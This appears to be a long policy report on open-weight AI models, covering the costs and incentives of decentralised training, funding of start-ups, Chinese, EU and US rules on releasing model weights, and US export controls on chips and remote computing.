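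The largest open models are also using more compute. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in December 2024. If Kimi K3 took the full 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026, training compute for the largest Chinese open models has grown about threefold a year. The table shows how long decentralised training would need to catch up from December 2026, assuming Covenant-72B is still its largest run then.

| Growth of decentralised runs | Open frontier stays at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Open frontier grows 3 times a year | Open frontier grows 5 times a year |
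|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times a year | 1.2 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 times a year | 2.3 years | 7.3 years | Never |
| 3 times a year | 3.4 years | Never | Never |

The middle row is a reasonable central guess if 2026 was just a slow year. In that row, decentralised training would catch up in 2029 if open developers stopped increasing their compute, but not until 2034 if they kept increasing it as before. Overtaking Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly twice as much compute, would take three to seven months longer than the times in the first column.

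Matching the compute would not guarantee an equally good model. A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 580 peers like Covenant's, each with eight B200 GPUs, whereas Covenant's run averaged 17. Under the rule of thumb that having eight times as many sites reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.5, the network would need about twice as much compute to make up for the extra sites. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) already calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

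### Why people contribute

Some contributors want AI to depend less on a few large companies. BTC-Echo's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it gives people outside Big Tech a way to take part. The organiser doesn't have to pay for this motive, but it works best with people who already own a suitable graphics card.

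A single donor can provide more computing power than many participants in a decentralised network combined. In September 2026, a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing power for Marin, an open research project. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin's model has 23 billion active parameters and was due to finish pre-training on 1 December, after processing 18 trillion tokens. This training run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as all of Covenant's peers provided.

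Tokens (units of a cryptocurrency, not pieces of text) can attract people who don't care about the cause. Covenant's contributors earned TAO, the currency of the Bittensor blockchain. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an early report on the run, explains that participants called validators deposit tokens as a stake and assign the rewards. The payments come largely from newly issued currency, so the organiser doesn't need revenue from the model. The cost falls on TAO holders, because each new coin dilutes the value of theirs, and on whoever buys the coins that contributors sell.

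Since December 2025, Bittensor has issued 3,600 of its TAO tokens a day, half as many as before. In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, sold about 37,000 TAO for roughly $10.2 million, or $276 each. At that price, the daily issue is worth about $1 million. This budget has to support 128 separate projects, called subnets, of which language-model training is only one.

Dare's sale also shows how unreliable the pay can be. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, reports that he left Bittensor and accused one of its founders of controlling it centrally. TAO's price fell by 20% to 28%, so every contributor's future rewards were worth less, while their GPU rent stayed the same. But other participants restarted the abandoned subnets from the published code, so the network survived the loss of its main developer.

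The third incentive is a share in the finished model. Jake Brukhman, the head of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, argues for this in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026). Open models are expensive to build but cost almost nothing to copy, so their developers depend on a company willing to absorb the losses. Brukhman argues that a large enough network could pay for itself if contributors earned a return from the model. His firm has investments in this field, and his account is optimistic. He writes that Pluralis used "thousands" of GPUs, while Pluralis reports 330 machines in its own paper.

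### What contributors cost compared with a cluster

Cruz puts the rent for a machine with eight B200s at about $50 an hour. At that rate, keeping one in the Covenant run for 81 days would cost about $97,000, which explains why so few people took part. Even with rewards, there were too few peers to reach the target number of tokens in time, so Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule.

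The comparison below includes all active peers, 24.4 on average, because those whose updates the system rejected also had to pay for their machines. The cluster figures use the same assumptions as for Mistral Large 4, with no allowance for failures.

| | Covenant-type network | Rented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Useful speed per GPU (FLOP per second) | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Share of the work that counts | 69% | 100% |
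| Rent per GPU-hour | $6.25 | $4 |
| Cost of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $100 million | $25 million |

At the April price, a 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would use up all the tokens Bittensor issues in those 100 days. The higher rent explains part of the cost difference, but at $4 per GPU-hour the network would still cost two and a half times as much as the cluster.

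Older chips make it cheaper to join a network, but they don't necessarily make training cheaper. Macrocosmos split its model across 16 A100s, which together rent for as little as $20 an hour. Cruz says this is 2.5 times cheaper than a Covenant peer, but the A100s are also about 2.5 times slower, so each dollar buys roughly the same amount of computing.

The network would be much cheaper if it used hardware that would otherwise sit idle. The owners of that hardware would only have to cover electricity, about 25 cents an hour for each data-centre GPU. At that rate, the computing for Covenant-72B would have cost around $100,000. The economic case for decentralised training therefore depends on finding idle machines. Few people leave a B200 idle when they can rent it out for several dollars an hour, so the best prospects are gaming cards and old chips. These are also the hardest to use for a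 very large model, because each can hold only a small part of it.

### Where the venture money goes

The $145 million that start-ups had raised by mid-2025 went mainly to Nous Research ($50 million), Gensyn ($43 million), Prime Intellect ($20 million) and Flower Labs ($20 million). Pluralis had raised $7.6 million. Two rounds in 2026 added more than all of these combined. Prime Intellect raised $130 million in July, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), and Nous raised $90 million in October.

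Little of the new money seems intended for training over the internet. Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* that Nous will spend its share on a business version of its AI agent. Prime Intellect has over 6,000 customers for its computing and training tools and says they bring in more than $100 million a year. Palazzolo calls it a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company specialising in AI, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*.

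The two companies' choices make financial sense. Prime Intellect's July funding round would pay for five runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on rented clusters, without slow connections or unreliable contributors. A start-up that can raise enough money for a very large model no longer needs volunteers to supply the chips and can train the way other companies do, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3.

### Would the models stay open?

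Volunteers and donors can insist on open weights because they expect no financial return. Token rewards are also compatible with open weights, because contributors get paid for training the model whether or not anyone later buys access to it. Covenant-72B, for example, has an Apache licence. This funding lasts only as long as investors keep buying the token. If they start asking what income supports its price, the network will have a reason to charge for its models.

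From the start, contributors who own a share of the model have a reason to restrict copying, because their shares may earn nothing if other firms can host the model for free. Brukhman's proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem he describes unless the network restricts copying, as Pluralis intends to do.

A network could compromise by publishing the weights under a licence like the one Moonshot now uses, which requires large hosting firms to reach an agreement with the developer. Most people could then use the model freely while contributors earned something from the biggest commercial users. But the network would need a company or foundation to negotiate with those firms and sue the ones that didn't pay.

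## Which rules limit the release of model weights?

None of the main rules in force in China, the EU and the United States in December 2026 forbids publishing the weights of a very large model. China came closest in October, when it proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of its largest and strongest models, but it promised to grant the licence almost automatically for open-source releases. The EU and some US states allow publication but attach duties such as safety tests and incident reports.

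### What China already requires

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any export of those technologies. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to confuse registration, which has been compulsory since the day of the announcement, with the licensing requirement, which is still a draft.

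The previous version of this long-standing catalogue, translated by CSET as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), has two parts, a list of technologies that may not leave China and a much longer list of restricted ones. The interim registration is new, and ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions.

An exporter has to register before it:

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad;
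- licenses a technology in China for use abroad, which according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal includes licensing model weights;
- comes under foreign ownership or control;
- does anything else the commerce ministry specifies.

The registration form was designed for sales. Exporters must enter the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A developer who puts weights on a public website has no single recipient and charges nothing. ChinaTalk points out that the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, and the ministry may expect to learn about open releases that way. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

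Registration does not seem to have slowed anyone down so far. On 22 October a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Neither company had a model above 2 trillion parameters, so they may have registered because their models rank highly, or to be safe. The broadcaster would be unlikely to publicise a refusal, so these two cases are weak evidence of how other registrations have gone.

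### The draft licence and its three triggers

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It has "global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or inference. A developer could therefore need a licence to publish its training code even if it kept the weights private.

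The compute trigger hardly matters for today's open models. A mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in pre-training, and even Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need 160 trillion. The parameter trigger is much easier to reach, but a developer can avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

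The top-ten trigger is the broadest and the least predictable. The draft counts rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, but doesn't name any. The rankings can be based on overall performance, specialised skills, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures. A cheap, popular model could qualify through the number of calls alone, even if a dozen others were more capable. A developer also can't be sure when it starts training whether its model will qualify, because the rank depends on what competitors have released by the day of export.

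Some of the other entries apply to models of any size. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting models that are provided as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law. It also lists a licence requirement for those trained on "important data", the category below. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model can be exempt from the licence requirement if the important data were lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the model meets several safety conditions. The entries apply even if the developer exports only the weights and not the data.

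Another entry covers AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities, and one covers the software that runs clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. These rules are more likely to apply to a fully open release than to an open-weight one, because a fully open release also includes data and training code.

### How the draft treats open releases

Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be outside China's export controls. Developers would still need a licence for a first release, but the commerce ministry promises "automatic" licensing for open-sourcing. A ministry spokesperson says in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) that developers could basically export as soon as they have filed.

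The ordinary procedure is much slower. Under China's regulations on technology trade, an exporter of restricted technology first applies for permission to negotiate, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. It then submits the signed contract for a second check of up to 15 working days. Together the two reviews can take up to nine weeks, which would be a serious delay for a company trying to release a model the week after a rival's.

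How a company delivers a model matters as much as the model itself:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Licence, promised automatically |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
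| Gives the weights to one foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |

Publishing the weights is therefore easier than supplying them privately to a foreign bank, but selling access to a closed model is easier than either. The draft gives companies such as Alibaba, which did not release the weights of its latest flagship model, one more small reason to keep their models closed.

Applied to particular models, the triggers give these results:

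| Model | 10²⁶ FLOP? | 2 trillion parameters? | Top ten? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No, at most about 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, third on one major index at its release | No control on the weights, which are already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No, at most about 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Probably | No control on the weights, which are already public |
| A new Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters | Almost certainly not | No | Depends on the rankings that week | Licence only if it makes a top ten |
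| A new Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Licence, automatic if the developer publishes the weights |

The exclusion for Kimi K3 covers only what Moonshot has published. K3's training data pipeline and unpublished code would need a licence. If another Chinese firm post-trained K3, the resulting model would probably need one too, because it would be a new set of weights with 2.8 trillion parameters.

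### Is China closing the door?

Beijing may want the power to block releases later. Chinese developers have so far published weights without asking permission, but under the draft they would need the state's approval for the models that matter most. The ministry could then stop granting licences automatically without changing the list of controlled technologies. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, who thinks Beijing increasingly sees the cyber capabilities of its best models as strategic assets. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to release very large models quickly, before the rules become final.

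The draft can also be read as protecting openness. The ministries singled out open-sourcing for the quickest procedure, when they could have used the ordinary one or banned open-sourcing for models above a certain size. China's foreign trade law already uses automatic licences to monitor trade in some goods, and the ministry has to grant these to anyone who applies properly. If the new licence works the same way, the government will be able to track what leaves the country but not stop it.

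The second reading fits what has happened so far. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well above the parameter threshold, within three weeks of the announcement. But the promise of automatic licences is not yet law, and neither ministry has published the conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat the promise as an existing exemption. The effect of the final rules will depend mainly on whether they require the ministry to grant the licence or only allow it to.

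The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have followed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the changes a proposal.

The draft covers anyone who exports the technology, so it applies to universities and state laboratories as well as companies. It does not affect developers outside China who build on Chinese weights they have already downloaded.

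### The EU's lighter duties for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates models by their compute and their licence. The European Commission's guidelines treat a language model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, which includes BLOOM and Covenant-72B. The provider of such a model has four basic duties:

- to keep technical documentation for regulators;
- to give information to companies that build on the model;
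- to have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

Some of the largest open-weight models probably don't qualify for the exemption. The guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro and Meta's for Muse Spark Open require large hosting firms to sign an agreement before hosting the models, so both companies probably have all four duties. A company that adds such a clause to recover its training costs loses the exemption.

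The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

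Protecting weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, so the EU's 2025 code of practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, requires protection only until the developer publishes the weights. Incident reporting is harder to adapt, since the developer of an open-weight model can't see what most users do with it and would depend on news reports, researchers and hosting firms to find out about a serious incident.

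The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

#### Mistral and the public models

Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral Large 4 is above the threshold, but Mistral must know. If the model is above it, the company has to do the risk work but can still publish the weights. Mistral sells both open and closed services to European companies and governments, which expect much of this paperwork anyway, and it signed the code of practice in 2025. A company of its size can therefore manage the extra duties.

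Public builders may find it harder than companies to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for models trained above a compute threshold. The first version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, used about two-thirds of that compute, but Apertus 2.0 could exceed the threshold. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market. If Apertus 2.0 exceeded the threshold, a few members of the project's small core team would have to spend much of their time on risk assessments.

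The threshold is also badly suited to this case, since Apertus took more compute to train than the much stronger Kimi K2. The Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, and an academic team would have a good argument if its model were weaker than several others already available for download.

The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but universities can't rely on this exemption for a model like Apertus, which is meant for schools, companies and the public. A university might instead argue that it isn't "making available" the model as the Act defines this, because the definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". This argument is uncertain, because the same definition includes models supplied free of charge.

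### US export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration created a short-lived US export control on model weights, listed as ECCN 4E091. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It did not restrict open-weight models, because officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in controlling a model weaker than one anyone could download.

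In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. ChinaTalk dates the end of the rule to that month, but the entry apparently stayed in the regulations until the Commerce Department removed it in November 2026. The removal did not affect open developers because the entry had never covered them.

The government has since shown that it can control weights without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of its Mythos and Fable models. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department later authorised release to some trusted partners, and by early July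 it had withdrawn the order, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

Anthropic's models are closed, so the letter did not settle whether the department could stop an open release in the same way. Export regulations generally don't apply to technology that its owner has published without restrictions on further distribution. A developer could argue that publishing the weights takes them outside the department's power. The department could reply that the weights were under its control until they were published, and that uploading them sends them to every foreign country. A company with government contracts might well obey such a letter rather than challenge it in court.

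### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a report on the model before releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Fines for these large developers can reach $1 million per violation.

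The law does not exempt open-weight models, but it also does not require developers to get approval before publishing weights. None of the largest open models has reached the law's training-compute threshold. The closest, Llama 3.1 405B, used 38% of that amount. Grok 3 would be the first open model above the threshold if xAI published its weights and the estimates of its training compute are right.

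New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have directly restricted releases by forbidding large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have found it difficult to rule out that risk for an open-weight model, which they can't monitor or withdraw. The governor negotiated changes that replaced most of the text with rules like California's, including the same thresholds for compute and revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also uses thresholds for compute and revenue.

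New York's 2025 bill exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research, but California's law appears to have no such exemption. Its revenue threshold would not necessarily exclude universities either, because a big research university with a hospital can take in several billion dollars a year. In practice, the state laws don't reach universities because they lack the chips to train models large enough to be covered. The largest public training run with published figures used less than a fourteenth of the compute at which the laws begin to apply.

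### Are weights speech?

Any US law that required a licence to publish model weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is a requirement to get government permission before publishing.

The closest precedents come from encryption software, which the US government used to treat as a weapon under its export rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A panel of another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but that court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case and never issued a new one.

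The same protection may not extend to weights, and no US court appears to have decided the question. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes weights by hand or can learn an idea directly from reading 2.8 trillion numbers. A government lawyer would compare weights to a machine, which the state can regulate like any other dangerous product. The developer's lawyer would answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is a normal way to share scientific results.

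Even if weights are speech, a court might uphold limits on releasing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Such a rule must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on releasing models that could help someone make a biological weapon would be more likely to survive a challenge than a ban on releasing any model above a certain size, because many large models lack that ability.

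The state laws raise a weaker version of the problem. They compel speech by making companies publish reports, but courts often allow the government to require factual statements about a product. Companies could still object to having to give opinions about their own models' risks.

A First Amendment victory would not help all three routes equally. A US company, a private university or a contributor to a decentralised network could claim the right to publish, but a federal laboratory could not use the First Amendment against the government it belongs to. Moonshot, in Beijing, has no free speech rights under the US Constitution, but Americans who wanted to download its models could argue that they have a right to receive them. They could cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist publications only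 to people who asked for them.

### Who is responsible for a decentralised run?

All of these laws apply to a person or organisation that develops or exports the model. The table shows who each rule applies to in December 2026, and who would probably have to comply if a network had trained the model.

| Rule | Status | Routes it reaches | Responsible party in a decentralised run |
|---|---|---|---|
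| China, registration | In force | Companies, public bodies and networks exporting listed technology from China | Whoever sends the technology abroad |
| China, licence | Draft | The same, for models that meet a trigger | The same |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | In force | All three, above 10²³ FLOP | The organiser that releases the model under its name |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Mainly companies, above 10²⁵ FLOP | The same |
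| US export controls | No general rule on weights | None at present | Whoever receives a letter |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies, above 10²⁶ FLOP | Whoever trained the model or started the training |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Companies, above 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |

For existing networks, the developer is usually easy to identify. Pluralis organised and controlled the Agora run, so it would be the developer under any of these laws. California's wording fits this case well because it covers a person who "initiated" the training, even if others did most of the work. A contributor with one graphics card would not qualify as a developer because they supplied only a tiny part of the compute.

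China's draft rules could affect contributors much earlier, during training. In a DiLoCo-type run, every participant regularly receives the full set of weights. If some participants were in China and others abroad, and the model had more than 2 trillion parameters, these exchanges might count as technology exports. The draft provides for automatic licences for joint research using foreign resources, which might cover such a run, but someone would have to apply before the first exchange. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, giving people a model mainly so that they can help develop it does not count as deploying it.

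The rules are harder to apply when a network keeps running without its organiser, as Covenant's did. If the remaining participants trained a model and uploaded it under a pseudonym, EU regulators would first look for the person behind the account. They could also turn to companies that use the model. According to the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the provider's duties.

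In 2023 a federal judge in California also held a leaderless group responsible, ordering Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by votes of its token holders, to pay a fine of about $640,000. The judge accepted the regulator's argument that the group was an unincorporated association that could be sued like a company. Nobody defended the group in court, so the argument has not been properly tested. A court that followed this approach might hold the validators of a training network responsible, since they decide which contributions to reward.

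For now, decentralised models are too small for most of these rules to apply. Covenant-72B used about 1/20 of the compute at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin, and less than 1/200 of the threshold in California and New York. EU law still requires its developer to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, the same two duties that apply to any other open-source model of its size.

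## How do limits on chips and rented computing power affect each route?

US limits on chips mainly affect Chinese companies, which have built the largest open models since December 2024. The US first restricted direct sales to China, then sales through third countries, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted chip rentals in foreign data centres. The newest rule will probably delay the next very large Chinese models without stopping them. It also makes chips harder to buy for public projects in Singapore, Brazil and a few other countries. Most decentralised networks are too small for the rule to affect them.

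### How the US closed the ways to its chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that stayed within the limits, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover those chips too.

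The US has since slightly loosened its limits on direct sales. Under a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reviews applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, if the seller meets certain conditions. Previously, it refused such applications by default. The newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

The 2023 rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any other country if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Moonshot AI therefore can't avoid the restriction by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

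Renting chips was easier than buying them. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips in Malaysia that they were not allowed to buy. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans.

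The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. It expects the share to reach a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

### What the new rule requires

A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case.

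WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer of the chips. Even a data centre that already owns its chips therefore needs a licence before it gives Chinese customers more than the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

Nvidia and other sellers must ask each foreign data centre how it screens its clients and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those clients. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, notes that "knowledge" already includes being aware that such use is highly probable.

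An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "linked data centers" as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Their combined computing power counts toward the limit even if they are connected only digitally.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports it. Alibaba could therefore keep renting chips abroad to recommend products to shoppers, but not to train Qwen.

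A separate rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely to be passed on to China. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company don't need a licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only deals between pre-approved parties are exempt.

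More countries could face restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

The rule restricts exports and transfers abroad, so, taken literally, it would let Moonshot rent any number of chips installed in the United States. An American cloud company might still refuse to serve it because of the political risk.

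### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

TPP stands for total processing performance, which BIS uses to compare chips:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

An H100 can do about 495 trillion steps per second with 16-bit numbers, and each step is two operations, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips.

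| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Dividing 12 million by 16 gives the combined peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

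This is a little over a tenth of the largest Chinese runs of 2026. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than two years at the limit, and finishing it in 90 days would require about 6,500 H100s. The limit is tighter for the B300, whose high TPP comes from very fast 4-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit speed assumed for Mistral's chips, 222 B300s would perform only about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The limit is less of an obstacle to setting a record for total parameters. Chips at the limit could train a model like Kimi K2 in under four months. They could train a mixture of experts with 3 trillion total parameters, which needs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about six months. This larger model would have slightly more parameters than Kimi K3 but would probably be weaker. The developer would also need more chips for experiments and post-training.

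As worded, the limit also seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If Alibaba were already using 700 H100s at a site, Moonshot could rent only about 50 more there without a licence.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal dispute is whether BIS can regulate chip rentals at all. BIS earlier advised that a cloud company sends its customer no hardware, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not passed it. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that BIS now claims much of this power without the new law.

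The rule can reasonably be defended because it formally controls the sale and transfer of chips according to how the recipient will use them, and BIS has long had other controls of that kind. The duty on a data centre that already has its chips and changes nothing is harder to defend. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a data centre would be breaking.

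BIS also says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", since many companies had relied on the older advice.

Congress could settle the question of authority for the future. On 12 November, three House committee chairmen asked for the Remote Access Security Act to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. Until then, a data centre that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply instead of suing, because BIS threatens to impose future export restrictions on those that don't comply. BIS is accepting comments on the rule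 until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### Will Chinese developers run short?

EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not come out until 2027. The gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 or more.

A doubling of the time needed would be a much bigger effect than the national average suggests. If a developer lost a quarter of its computing power, the same work would take a third longer. It would have to lose half for the work to take twice as long. A loss that large is plausible for a start-up that rents most of its chips abroad, but Moonshot has not disclosed where it trains.

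Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, even DeepSeek, which used to train in China on older chips, depends on hardware it can't legally buy. But the claim comes from a post on X, and the companies could have gained access to the chips in several ways.

Chinese chips are the most important long-term alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 and aims to release it in 2027. Singh reports that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so they would have to rewrite and retest much of their training code before switching. Asia Financial reported a year ago that Chinese chips did not yet match even Nvidia's less advanced ones. If a Chinese chip did half as much useful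 work as an H100, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 13,000 of them for 90 days.

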